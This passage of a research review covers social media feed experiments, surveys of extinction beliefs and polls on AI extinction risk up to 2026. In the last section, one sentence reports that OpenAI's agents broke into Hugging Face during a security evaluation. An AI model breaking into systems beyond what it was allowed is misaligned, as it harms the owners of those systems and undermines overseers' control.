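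The results for warmth only just pass the 5% significance threshold (P = 0.035 and 0.036), and the true effects could be anywhere from almost nothing to more than four points. But if hostile posts had no effect, two separate experiments would both pass that threshold in the predicted direction only about once in 1,600 attempts, so the posts very probably do have some effect.

The surveys in the feed measured emotion when a difference was most likely. In the first experiment, people in the control group answered just after seeing a hostile post, while people in the treatment group saw the survey where that post would have been. The five-point difference is therefore mostly an immediate reaction, like those Milli and colleagues recorded to single tweets. When the researchers later asked people how often they had felt various emotions on social media that week, they found no significant differences.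 The feelings may have passed quickly, or a question with answers from "never" to "all the time" may have been too coarse to detect them.

Oddly, removing nine-tenths of the hostile posts had no more effect than adding about a quarter more. According to ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart*, the inserted posts were more intensely hostile than usual, which could explain this result. The estimates are also imprecise enough to hide a real difference. The study is therefore much better evidence that hostile posts affect people than of how much each one affects them.

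### Engagement with a calmer feed

The paper's findings on engagement changed between versions. The first version, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), found no significant change in the time people spent on X or in the share of posts they liked or reposted. ScienceBlog reports that in the published version, people with calmer feeds spent somewhat less time on X and liked fewer posts in total, but responded to a slightly larger share of the posts they saw.

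X may therefore have a modest commercial reason to leave hostile posts where they are. But an exploratory analysis in the first version found that hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones, though political posts got more than other posts. So ranking posts by engagement could spread hostility partly because it favours political posts, even if users don't prefer hostile ones.

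### What the method adds to word counting

Piccardi and colleagues used a language model to assess what each post expressed as a whole, whereas the 2012 Facebook study relied on word lists. The model's ratings matched those of trained human raters about as closely as the raters matched one another. Piccardi and colleagues also asked people directly about their feelings, so their results do not depend on whether people's posts reveal their moods.

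When asked questions, people may give the answers they think researchers want, but such demand effects seem unlikely to explain much here, since 74% of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X. In the first experiment, the extension only reordered posts, so people could still reach the hostile ones by scrolling. Northeastern University quotes Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, as saying that they wanted to avoid concerns about censorship.

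The researchers moved only posts about party conflict. A report that scientists fear a pandemic could be just as upsetting, but the model would have left it in place if it expressed none of the eight attitudes. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about frightening news.

### Feeds without an algorithm

Turning off engagement ranking altogether has had less effect on attitudes. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) switched some Facebook and Instagram users to a newest-first feed for three months during the 2020 US election. The study included more than 20,000 Facebook users and about as many Instagram users, according to the journalist Mathew Ingram.

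People with chronological feeds spent much less time on both platforms. They saw more political content and more from untrustworthy sources, but on Facebook they also saw less uncivil content and more from moderate friends. None of this significantly changed how polarised they were or how much they knew about politics. Samples this large can usually detect effects of around 0.05 standard deviations, so any average change in attitudes was probably small.

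A related experiment removed all reshared posts from some Facebook users' feeds for three months. Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023) reports that these users saw far less political news but did not become more or less polarised.

Meta, which owns both platforms, collaborated on this research and funded it, so critics could suspect that it influenced the results. An independent experiment on X makes that less likely. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 American users to set their feed to either algorithmic or chronological for seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Switching from the algorithmic to the chronological feed did not change users' political attitudes, just as on Facebook and Instagram.

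Among the 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm became more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations on an index of opinions about policy and current events. They were 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. They were also more likely to prioritise the problems that Republicans stress, such as inflation, immigration and crime, a change that resembles agenda-setting.

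Gauthier and colleagues suggest that this happens because the algorithm changes whom people follow. People who switched to the algorithm followed more conservative activists, whose posts would also appear in a chronological feed. By the end of the experiment, their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had not switched. Turning the algorithm off does not reverse this change, because people still follow the accounts it led them to.

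The asymmetry is probably not due to chance. If turning the algorithm off fully reversed the effect of turning it on, the index should have fallen by about 0.12. Instead, it rose by an estimated 0.02, and the data rule out a fall of more than about 0.03. But the two groups had chosen their original settings themselves. The asymmetry remained after the researchers adjusted for differences in age, education and similar traits, but people who seek out a chronological feed may also differ in ways that nobody measured.

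The algorithm also showed people less from news organisations, whose posts made up 27% of the chronological feeds and 11% of the algorithmic ones. It showed them more from political activists and entertainment accounts. If posts about threats to humanity follow the same pattern, people who use X's algorithm will hear about these threats less from journalists and more from campaigners. The two groups may frame the danger quite differently, so research on newspapers could be a poor guide to what these users see.

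### Beliefs about other people

Engagement ranking can also change how people see their society. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an eight-week experiment with 2,000 American users of Bluesky, a platform that lets outsiders build feeds. The researchers randomly assigned people to an engagement-ranked feed, a chronological one, or one that reduced the influence of the most extreme and prolific users.

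Before the 2024 election, the engagement-ranked feed contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed, and after the election it contained nearly 80% more. Its users came to see the people in their network as more hostile to the opposing party. They also underestimated how inappropriate other people found toxic posts, but they did not post, like or share differently.

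This is closer to the "mean world" of cultivation theory than anything in the other feed experiments. But users may have been partly right, because people choose their own networks and the people in them may really have been hostile. Thinking that one's contacts are angry is also very different from expecting society to break down.

### Leaving social media

Leaving Facebook or Instagram entirely for several weeks seems to make people feel only slightly better. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) asked some people to deactivate their account for the six weeks before the 2020 US election, and others for only the first of those weeks. They found that the longer break improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook users and 0.04 for Instagram users.

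If the answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.06 standard deviations means that a randomly chosen person who stayed off Facebook would feel better than a randomly chosen person from the comparison group about 51.7% of the time. The experiment can't show how much of this small effect is due to news, because people who leave Facebook also stop seeing friends' holiday photos, stop arguing with relatives there and spend several fewer hours looking at a screen.

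Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues made a narrower change, using a browser extension to hide toxic posts and comments on Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks. Toxic meant rude or disrespectful and likely to drive people out of a discussion. Hiding them raised symptoms of anxiety and depression by 0.15 standard deviations, and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms of either by 12 percentage points.

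Several features of the study make this surprising result harder to dismiss. Hiding the same amount of content at random had no such effect, so gaps in the feed are an unlikely cause. Results were similar in both waves, one during an election campaign and one outside it, and symptoms were still higher six weeks after the main survey. The researchers compared each person's answers with their own earlier ones, so they could detect smaller effects among 664 people than they could have with a single survey. Still, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.25.

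Loneliness also rose, by 0.34 standard deviations. The harm to mental health was larger among people whose feeds contained more posts from ordinary users than from big accounts. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest that hiding an angry post can also hide what friends and political allies are talking about. If they are right, removing alarming posts about climate change or AI might not calm people, especially if the posts came from friends. But the extension hid only rude posts, so a polite warning about human extinction would have stayed in the feed.

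These results do not necessarily contradict those of Piccardi and colleagues. Hostile posts could make someone angrier for a minute, and removing them for six weeks could still make the same person lonelier. Also, one study measured anger and sadness in the moment, while the other measured symptoms of anxiety and depression.

### Adding news

Following the news on social media can make people better informed. Altay, Hoes and Wojcieszak (2025) asked 3,395 people in France and Germany to follow two accounts on Instagram or WhatsApp for two weeks with notifications turned on (*Following news on social media boosts knowledge, belief accuracy and trust*). The group asked to follow news accounts became more aware of current events, more trusting of journalism and better at telling true stories from false ones, according to UC Davis' *Mainstream News in Your Feed Sharpens Fact-Checking Skills*.

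In a larger American experiment, reported in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five alternative ways of ranking posts on Facebook, X and Reddit. The experiment included 9,386 people and ran for six months around the 2024 election. One ranking added posts from 95 credible news organisations until they made up as much as 15% of the feed. This slightly reduced hostility between the parties (by 0.044 standard deviations), but people with this feed did no better on questions about the news and reported slightly worse experiences of social media.

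The European participants got notifications and knew they were following the news, while the Americans could scroll past the extra posts without noticing them. The American extension also worked only on computers, and most people use social media on their phones. Placing a story in a feed may therefore do little unless people pay attention to it, and the same would be true of a warning about extinction.

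A few minutes of bad news can affect mood when people do pay attention. In *Brief exposure to social media during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Buchanan, Aknin and colleagues (2021) had people spend two to four minutes on Covid-19 news from Twitter or YouTube. Immediately afterwards, these people had less positive feelings than people who saw nothing, and in one of the two experiments they were also less optimistic. Stories about kind acts during the pandemic did not have this effect. Optimism is about the closest that such experiments come to measuring expectations, but general optimism is not an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. The researchers also measured it only straight after people saw the news.

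### Why some experiments find a change and others do not

The table below compares the main results. SD stands for standard deviations.

| Experiment | People | Change to the feed | Length | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piccardi and colleagues | 727 | Fewer hostile political posts on X | 1 week | Anger and sadness while scrolling; warmth towards opponents (0–100) | −5.1 and −3.7; +2.1 |
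| Piccardi and colleagues | 529 | More hostile political posts on X | 1 week | The same | +5.1 and +4.4; −2.5 |
| Guess and colleagues | Over 20,000 per platform | Newest posts first on Facebook or Instagram | 3 months | Polarisation and political knowledge | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 1,206 | X's algorithm switched on | 7 weeks | Opinions on policy and current events | 0.12 SD more conservative |
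| Gauthier and colleagues | 3,759 | X's algorithm switched off | 7 weeks | The same | None detected |
| Northwestern University | 2,000 | Engagement ranking on Bluesky | 8 weeks | Perceived hostility of the user's network | Increased |
| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 | Five alternative rankings on three platforms | 6 months | Hostility between parties; well-being | −0.03 SD; none detected |
| Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues | 664 | Toxic posts hidden on three platforms | 6 weeks | Anxiety and depression | 0.15 SD worse |
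| Allcott and colleagues | Two large samples | Facebook or Instagram deactivated | 6 weeks, compared with 1 | Happiness, depression and anxiety | 0.06 or 0.04 SD better |
| Altay and colleagues | 3,395 | Two news accounts added | 2 weeks | Knowledge, trust and recognition of true news | Increased |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from what replaced the posts people no longer saw. A chronological feed changes many things at once, and on Facebook it brought less incivility but more untrustworthy political content. These two changes could push attitudes in opposite directions and cancel out. Piccardi and colleagues moved only hostile posts. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation*, the data scientist Walter Quattrociocchi similarly argues that targeting hostility has a measurable effect, while adjusting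 the mix of political views often does little.

Results also depend on which outcome a study measures. Gauthier and colleagues found that X's algorithm changed opinions on current events but not feelings about the two parties, which many people have held for years. Someone who has never thought much about Zelensky can change their mind about him more easily. Few people have firm views on the probability of human extinction, so their estimates might also be easy to change, and just as easy to change back.

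Duration can't be the main explanation, because Piccardi and colleagues found an effect after a week, while Guess and colleagues found none after three months. The platform alone can't explain the difference either, since the two experiments on X reached different conclusions about feelings towards opponents. But platforms change, and Jennifer Allen and Joshua Tucker warn that findings about Twitter four years earlier might not apply to X, in a commentary Beckwith quotes in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X’s feed can alter political attitudes*.

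All these experiments may also miss effects that appear only when everyone's feed changes, rather than a few thousand. Stray and colleagues point out that journalists and politicians might write differently if platforms stopped rewarding outrage, and that users who see fewer divisive posts also share fewer.

### How to test beliefs about catastrophe

A recent laboratory-style experiment measured beliefs more directly than most studies of real feeds do. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026) describes how researchers changed the way an algorithm sampled and ranked posts for about 1,500 people. These simple changes affected what people came to believe. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users* reports that one of the researchers, Jason Burton, wants platforms to explore alternatives to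 engagement ranking, because some could improve how people deliberate online. Researchers could use people's own feeds to test whether similar changes affect beliefs about extinction.

Experiments that change people's feeds would have to add posts about extinction, because there would be too few to remove. Participants in Piccardi and colleagues' study saw an average of 158 posts a day. If one post in a thousand mentioned extinction, a participant would see one about every six days, and hiding it would hardly change the feed. A browser extension could instead insert two real posts a day about threats to humanity for four weeks, or 56 in total.

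Two comparison groups would help researchers identify what caused any change. One could receive posts about the same subjects without the catastrophe, such as AI in hospitals or the cost of flood defences, so that researchers could measure the effect of presenting a subject as a threat to humanity. The other could receive posts about something unrelated, such as sport, so that they could measure the overall effect of adding posts about catastrophe.

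Short surveys in the feed could measure fear, anger and sadness. Before and after the four weeks, participants would also estimate the chance of civilisational collapse this century and, separately, the chance of human extinction, and rate how important each risk is compared with other problems. To measure action, the researchers could let participants donate part of their payment to a charity that works on these risks. Two months later, they would ask the same questions again in a survey that appeared unrelated.

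Detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations normally takes about 1,600 people per group. If people's first and last answers correlated at 0.7, adjusting for the first answers would cut this to about 800 per group, or 2,400 for the three groups. About three-quarters of the people who qualified for Piccardi and colleagues' study finished it, and a study with the same completion rate would need to recruit around 3,200 people. But fewer than a quarter of those who answered Stray and colleagues' first survey answered the last one, several months later. At that rate, the study would need nearly 11,000.

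The researchers would also be testing whether they could frighten people, so they would need to warn participants beforehand that they might see distressing posts. They could use Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues' clinical questionnaires for anxiety and depression to check whether anyone was getting worse. If someone was, the extension could immediately stop inserting posts for that person. The researchers would still have to include that person in the final comparison, because leaving out the most distressed people would make the posts look less harmful than they were.

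## Surveys of who expects the end and what news they follow

Several surveys have asked people how likely humanity is to die out, which the feed experiments did not. A sizeable minority in each of four Western countries put the chance of extinction within a century at 50% or more. But people's answers depend heavily on how researchers word the question, and no survey shows that people get these estimates from the news.

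### How many people expect the end

*Public perceptions of future threats to humanity and different societal responses* (Randle and Eckersley, 2015) reports a survey of 2,073 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia in early 2013. Of these, 54% thought there was at least a 50% chance that "our existing way of life" would end within 100 years, and 24% thought there was at least a 50% chance that humans would be "wiped out" in that time. The average estimates of the two probabilities were 47% and 25%.

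The question about our way of life is a poor measure of how many people expect collapse. The way most people in Britain lived in 1913, with coal fires and horse-drawn deliveries, had ended by 2013, but British society had not collapsed. Some of the 54% may have expected that kind of change, and some may have hoped for it, since 78% of all participants agreed that people need to transform their worldview and way of life.

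The question about extinction is clearer, but a few very high answers raise the average. One participant in ten put the risk at 70% or more, while 61% put it at 20% or less. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in smaller samples. The median American estimate for the next 100 years was 5% in both 2022 and 2024, while the averages were 20% and 15%. The median among 143 people in China was 15%, but the difference from the American sample could be due to chance (P = 0.10).

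Even more people say they expect "the end of the world". *End of world beliefs are common, diverse* (Billet, White and colleagues, 2026) reports that about a third of 1,409 Americans believed it would come within their lifetime. The researchers recruited Catholics, mainline Protestants, evangelicals, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion to compare them. The sample probably over-represented Jews and Muslims, who are small minorities in the United States, so the true national share could be somewhat different. StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026) cites national polls in which 29% to 39% of Americans believed they were living in the end times, though many believers expect the end times to lead to a better world, not to extinction.

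### Human and divine endings

Earlier studies mostly asked whether people thought the end was near. *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) describes a questionnaire, developed by Billet and colleagues, that measures five dimensions of belief. Each participant also read about one randomly chosen type of global risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological. Participants then said how severe they thought the risk was, how much of it they would tolerate and whether they would support extreme action against it, such as martial law.

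| Dimension | What it measures | How people with higher scores responded |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness | How soon the end will come | Saw the risk as more severe and supported more extreme action |
| Human cause | Whether human actions will bring it about | Saw the risk as more severe |
| Divine cause | Whether God or another supernatural force will bring it about | Supported less extreme action |
| Personal control | How much influence the person has over it | Were more willing to accept drastic measures |
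| Emotional tone | Whether it will turn out to be good or bad (higher means good) | Tolerated more risk, but also supported more extreme action |

Someone who thinks carbon emissions will soon bring about the end therefore has a reason to support cutting them, while someone who thinks God has set the date may see little point. Many people seem to hold both beliefs. According to UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*, religious participants were as likely as others to think that humans play an important part in the fate of the species.

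The closeness result is evidence against the idea that people who expect the end soon stop caring about the future. UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?* quotes Billet saying that such people "care deeply". But the survey measured support for measures that somebody else would carry out, and a person's opinion about martial law is weak evidence of whether they would donate or vote.

Billet and colleagues could not explain why people who thought the end would be good supported extreme action to prevent disasters. Billet suggested to DW that people who expect a utopia afterwards, and expect to help bring it about, can tolerate threats that distress others. This could explain why they tolerate risk, but not why they support drastic prevention. StudyFinds reports that the extreme measures included overthrowing the government, so some participants may have supported them because they liked the idea of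 upheaval.

Beliefs about the end accounted for about 15% of the variation in how severe people thought the risks were, according to StudyFinds. This is a correlation of about 0.39, which is fairly strong for a survey of attitudes. But the researchers randomised only which risk people read about, not what they believed. Someone may conclude that humans will bring about the end because they already think climate change is severe.

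### How the question changes the answer

Randle and Eckersley's participants chose from eleven labelled probabilities. The lowest, "no chance, almost no chance", stood for 1 in 100, and the next for 1 in 10. Someone who thought the risk was one in a million had to overstate it, and anyone who thought it was 5% had to round up or down. The label for 2 in 10 was "slight possibility", which many people might choose for something they consider much less likely.

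Estimates were lower in a 2018 online survey in which 395 Americans could type in any percentage. Only 13% of them put the chance of extinction within 100 years at 50% or more, about half the share in the four-country survey. The samples also differed, so the answer format may not explain the whole gap. Half of the 2018 participants were asked whether humans would "go extinct" and half whether they would "be wiped out", but the wording made no significant difference.

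Asking when extinction will happen produces much lower figures still. Coleman and colleagues cite an earlier study in which only 3.1% of participants gave a time frame of 100 years or less. If the 24% in the four-country survey had meant their answers literally, we would expect far more than 3% of people to name a date within the century. Many of the 24% were probably using the scale to express worry, or a vague sense that extinction could happen.

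People also give higher estimates when a question names particular dangers. In 2023 Coleman and colleagues asked Americans about extinction "e.g., from nuclear war, an asteroid impact, advanced artificial intelligence", and the median was 12%. In 2024 they asked a different sample without naming any causes, and the median was 5%. The students Slovic and colleagues studied similarly underestimated the car faults that their diagram left out. Even more oddly, the median estimate for extinction from AI alone by 2100 was about 15% in an American survey cited in *British public perception of existential risks* (Elsey and Moss, 2024). That is three times the 5% that Coleman and colleagues found for all causes together over a longer period.

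A short lesson with no news about extinction can also change people's answers. Coleman and colleagues randomly assigned some people to spend 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of an outcome by how good or bad it would be. This group's average estimate of the chance of extinction was 15.2%, compared with 24.1% among people who had no lesson. This 8.9-point difference is larger than the 6.8-point rise that the Existential Risk Observatory found after people read or watched news about AI. A rise of a few points after a news story is therefore weak evidence that someone has formed a new, settled view.

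Yet the lesson did not change how people prioritised preventing extinction relative to problems such as healthcare and homelessness. How important people say it is also depends on how the question is asked. In one of the team's surveys, 63% agreed that reducing extinction risk should be society's very highest priority. When another sample ranked it against seven other issues, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

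In summer 2024, Elsey and Moss, of the research group Rethink Priorities, asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years, without suggesting any causes. The table compares the results with those of a 2023 YouGov poll that let people choose up to three causes from a list.

| Cause | Written unprompted | Chosen from YouGov's list |
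|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 58% | 38% |
| Nuclear war or weapons | 42% | 55% |
| Pandemics | 37% | 29% |
| Asteroids and other cosmic events | 25% | 20% |
| AI | 9% | 17% |

Most people wrote three causes, but those who chose from the list seem to have picked about two each. AI therefore made up about 3% of the unprompted answers and 8% or 9% of the answers chosen from the list. Elsey and Moss suggest that AI may not occur to people until they see it as an option, or that people may fear looking silly if they bring it up themselves. The ranking also depends on how researchers group the answers. Climate change comes first in the table, but 75% of people mentioned either weapons of mass destruction or war in general.

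These differences affect what a poll can show about the influence of news. When people list likely causes of extinction unprompted, as in the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys, heavy coverage of one danger could change their answers even if nobody thought extinction more likely. Asking for a percentage comes closer to measuring how likely people think extinction is, but many may be making up a number on the spot.

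### Anxious people and bad news

None of those surveys reported what news people followed. In the best-known study of news habits and outlook, *Doomscrolling evokes existential anxiety and fosters pessimism about human nature?*, Shabahang, Hwang and colleagues (2024) surveyed 620 university students in Iran and 180 in the United States. In both countries, students who doomscrolled more had more existential anxiety. Reynolds (2024) describes this association as moderate in *The creeping influence of doomscrolling*. In Iran, students who doomscrolled more also had a slightly lower opinion of other people. The American result was in the same direction but was not statistically significant.

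The two countries may not really differ in this respect. A simple correlation needs to be only about 0.08 to pass the usual significance threshold with Iran's 620 people, but about 0.15 with the other country's 180. If the true correlation were 0.1 in both countries, it would probably be significant only in Iran.

Existential anxiety also has little to do with existential risk. The questionnaire covered fear of one's own death, guilt and a sense that life is empty, so a student could score highly without expecting humanity to die out soon. The doomscrolling scale included statements such as "I have the urge to view more and more negative content on social media", so it partly measured compulsion. The researchers did not know what the students had read.

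In *Doomscrolling, mental health, and psychological well-being in adolescents and adults*, Li and Yin (2026) found a similar association between doomscrolling and anxiety, with an average correlation of 0.35 across twelve results. If both traits follow a bell curve, someone who doomscrolls more than most people has about a 61% chance of being more anxious than most, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. Li and Yin rated the certainty of this evidence as very low, mainly because the results varied widely and most studies surveyed people only once.

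One survey can't show whether bad news makes people anxious or anxious people look for bad news. A study of Turkish earthquake survivors, *'I cannot see ahead'*, found that distress predicted doomscrolling, while Shabahang and colleagues emphasise the opposite direction. Distress and doomscrolling could each increase the other. The earthquakes could also have caused both, by upsetting survivors and giving them good reason to follow the news.

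A shared cause could produce the whole correlation between doomscrolling and anxiety. If an anxious temperament had a correlation of 0.6 with both doomscrolling and current anxiety, those two would have a correlation of 0.36, almost exactly Li and Yin's average, even if neither affected the other.

### Following people over time

Researchers can learn more by surveying the same people repeatedly. Bounoua, Goodling and Sadeh (2021), in *Cross-Lagged Analysis of COVID-19-Related Worry and Media Consumption*, asked 87 American adults in three consecutive months of 2020 how much time they spent worrying about the pandemic and following news about it. They tested whether worry in one month predicted news use in the next, after accounting for earlier news use, and whether news use predicted the next month's worry, after accounting for earlier worry.

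People who worried more in the first month followed more news in the second, and people who followed more news in the second month worried more in the third. But news use in the first month did not predict worry in the second, and worry in the second month did not predict news use in the third. The study therefore found only two of the four links expected in a vicious circle of worry and news use. With 87 people, a study can reliably detect only correlations of about 0.3 or more, so it could easily have missed weaker links. The two significant results could also be partly due to chance.

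Adjusting for people's general tendency to worry did not change the results, which makes temperament a less likely explanation. But worry and news use both fell over the three months, and other changes in people's lives, such as a relative falling ill, could still have affected both.

A two-wave study, *Personal network protects, social media harms*, found that people who used social media more for news were more anxious later, but their initial anxiety did not predict how much they later used it. In an experiment by Buchanan and colleagues, a few minutes of pandemic news worsened people's mood. Together, these findings make it likely that news causes at least some of the worry.

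Hopelessness may be harder to change. A daily study of American students, *The Mental Health Impact of Daily News Exposure During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, found that pandemic news had no direct effect on hopelessness that day or the next, only an indirect link through greater worry about the virus. Some news also seemed to reduce the next day's general worry by making students more optimistic about the pandemic. News about a current outbreak can include reassuring facts, such as falling case numbers, but stories about extinction seldom do.

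No published study seems to have followed both people's news habits and their estimates of extinction risk over time. The pandemic studies provide good evidence that news can affect worry, but little evidence about whether it changes what people expect to happen to humanity.

### General pessimism

People can expect things to get worse without expecting a catastrophe. Randle and Eckersley describe a 2005 survey in which Australians had to choose between two futures, neither of which was extinction. In that survey, 66% expected "a bad time of crisis and trouble" this century and 23% expected a new age of peace and prosperity.

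The psychologists Adam Mastroianni and Daniel Gilbert used surveys of more than 12 million people to study one form of pessimism in *The illusion of moral decline* (2023). They found that people in at least 60 countries believe morality is declining, and that people have said so for at least 70 years. But when pollsters asked people how moral their contemporaries were, the answers stayed about the same over the years. Mastroianni and Gilbert argue that these ratings should have fallen if morality had been declining. The ratings could also have stayed steady, however, if people's standards slipped along with their behaviour.

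Mastroianni and Gilbert attribute the illusion to biased exposure and biased memory. People hear more about others' bad behaviour than their good behaviour, partly because of the news, but bad memories lose their emotional force faster than good ones. Suppose someone hears 60 bad stories and 40 good ones every year. After twenty years, three-quarters of the bad stories and a quarter of the good ones have lost their force, leaving 15 bad and 30 good. The present then seems 60% bad and the past only 33% bad, although the mix of stories hasn't changed.

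This account predicts that the illusion will be weaker when people judge friends and relatives, whom they know from experience, or a period before they were born, which they can't remember. Mastroianni and Gilbert found evidence for both predictions. They did not change the news people followed, so their studies don't show how much of the illusion comes from the media. But if they are right, steady bad news could create a sense of decline even if coverage never became more negative.

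Nobody seems to have tested whether people go on to conclude that civilisation will collapse. Randle and Eckersley's data suggest that general unease does affect estimates of extinction risk. People who worried more about their own lives, including work, health and loneliness, gave higher estimates (a correlation of 0.23). The correlation with worry about world problems was only slightly stronger (0.26). Randle and Eckersley think the estimates mostly express a loss of faith in the future. But a correlation of 0.23 accounts for only about 5% of the variation, so people evidently have other reasons for their answers too. StudyFinds reports that Billet and colleagues' questionnaire measured something distinct from general pessimism.

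News may also do little to change people's broad views of the world. *World Beliefs Moderate the Effects of Trauma and Severe Illness* reviews evidence that such beliefs are fairly stable and only weakly related to experience. For example, people who live in high-crime areas are hardly more likely than others to see the world as dangerous. If living near crime has so little effect, reading about it may not have much either. Supporters of cultivation theory could answer that the two groups have similar beliefs because they see the same amount of crime on television.

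### Religion, politics, fiction and real events

Religion seems to strongly influence what people expect. In the four-country survey, 30% of Americans put the chance of extinction within a century at 50% or more, compared with 19% of Britons. Americans were also much more likely to agree that the world faces a final conflict between good and evil (47%, compared with 31% to 33% in the other countries). In *Many fear the worst for humanity*, Randle attributes the American results to Christian belief in a coming apocalypse. Across all four countries, 58% of people who put the chance of extinction at 50% or more expected this final conflict, twice the share among everyone else. Some of them may have been thinking of a prophecy when they answered the question about extinction.

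Religious beliefs can also change how people react to the same news story. In the first two experiments in *It's the end of the world and I feel fine* (2016), people who firmly believed in an immortal soul were less resistant than others to an article predicting the end of humanity. In three further experiments, thinking about symbolic immortality (survival through something other than the soul) made these believers more resistant to scientific evidence of such an end. A survey could therefore find no average link between news and belief because it combines groups that respond in opposite ways.

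Politics seems to affect which danger people name more than whether they expect the end. Conservatism explained less than 6% of the variation in Billet and colleagues' measures of belief. In Britain, Labour and Liberal Democrat voters were more likely than Conservative and Reform voters to name climate change as a cause of extinction. Reform voters tended to be the most likely to name AI, although their party's manifesto had not mentioned the subject. Elsey and Moss suggest that, because fewer Reform voters named climate change, more of them had an answer left for another cause.

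The surveys provide even less evidence about fiction. *The Day After* made many viewers think more about nuclear war, but none of the surveys reports whether people who watch more disaster films are more likely to expect extinction. People whose ideas about AI come from films may also pay more attention to news about it, so researchers who measured only news habits could mistake an effect of fiction for an effect of news.

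Real events are the hardest influence to separate from news, because most people learn about distant wars and disasters from journalists. Randle and Eckersley think disasters and their "sustained and graphic media coverage" have reinforced warnings about the future. But Eckersley (2020), in *Bushfires, coronavirus and economic turmoil provoke existential fears for humanity's future*, recalls that surveys in the 1980s, long before social media, found people mainly pessimistic about the world's prospects. Engagement ranking can't have caused that pessimism, but television news might have, and so might the thousands of nuclear weapons the superpowers had aimed at each other.

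## AI extinction coverage and opinion polls, 2023 to 2026

In small online surveys, Americans now name AI as a likely cause of human extinction more than three times as often as they did in December 2022. But in larger polls, the share who say they are concerned that AI will end the human race was almost the same in April 2026 as in April 2023. Stories about that danger became far more prominent at least twice in those years and again in September 2026, so we can check whether opinion changed when coverage did.

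### The warnings

The first surge in coverage of AI extinction risk came in 2023. In March, more than 1,000 technology leaders signed an open letter calling for developers to pause work on certain large AI systems for at least six months. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In November Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit, which brought another wave of stories about threats to humanity.

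The surge of September 2026 followed a summer of incidents. In July, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a researcher left Anthropic in the second week of September and accused the company of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published an essay urging the leading American AI companies to cooperate on slowing development. Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the idea. President Trump dismissed the warnings about existential risk, according to *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (Anadolu Agency, 2026).

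### Naming AI without a prompt

The Existential Risk Observatory asks Americans to list, from most to least probable, three events that "could potentially cause human extinction within the next 100 years". It counts people as aware of the risk from AI if they list AI or something similar, such as "robots" or "computers", but not "technology". The share counted as aware was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the latest survey.

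The Observatory recruits 300 people through Prolific, a website where people take paid surveys. If every survey had that many respondents, the total rise, measured at 17 points, could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 23 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The rise from 12% to 15%, during the year of the extinction statement and the British summit, could easily be due to chance. The later rise from 15% to 24% is probably not due to chance (P = 0.005).

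The Existential Risk Observatory calls its method rough. Some participants don't take the questions seriously or contradict themselves, so it trusts the trend more than the 24% figure. People who know the argument about AI but think nuclear war, climate change and pandemics are more likely also count as unaware. The Observatory asked for percentages too, and many people gave a number, sometimes a high one, even if they saw no existential risk from AI. It reports that the two measures usually moved in the same direction.

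### Concern when pollsters ask

On 3 April 2023 the polling company YouGov (2023) asked American adults how concerned they were, if at all, about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". It has since repeated the question with almost the same wording.

| Fieldwork | People | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 | 46% |
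| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| 27 November – 3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| March 2025 | – | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% |
| 31 March – 2 April 2026 | 1,099 | 45% |

The first poll might have exaggerated concern, because YouGov had just asked people about the proposed pause and mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". In the second poll, YouGov therefore moved the pause question after the one about extinction, asked about eight other possible causes, and let people answer that AI could not possibly end humanity. The total concerned about AI was still 46%. More people were concerned about nuclear weapons (66%), world war (66%), a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%).

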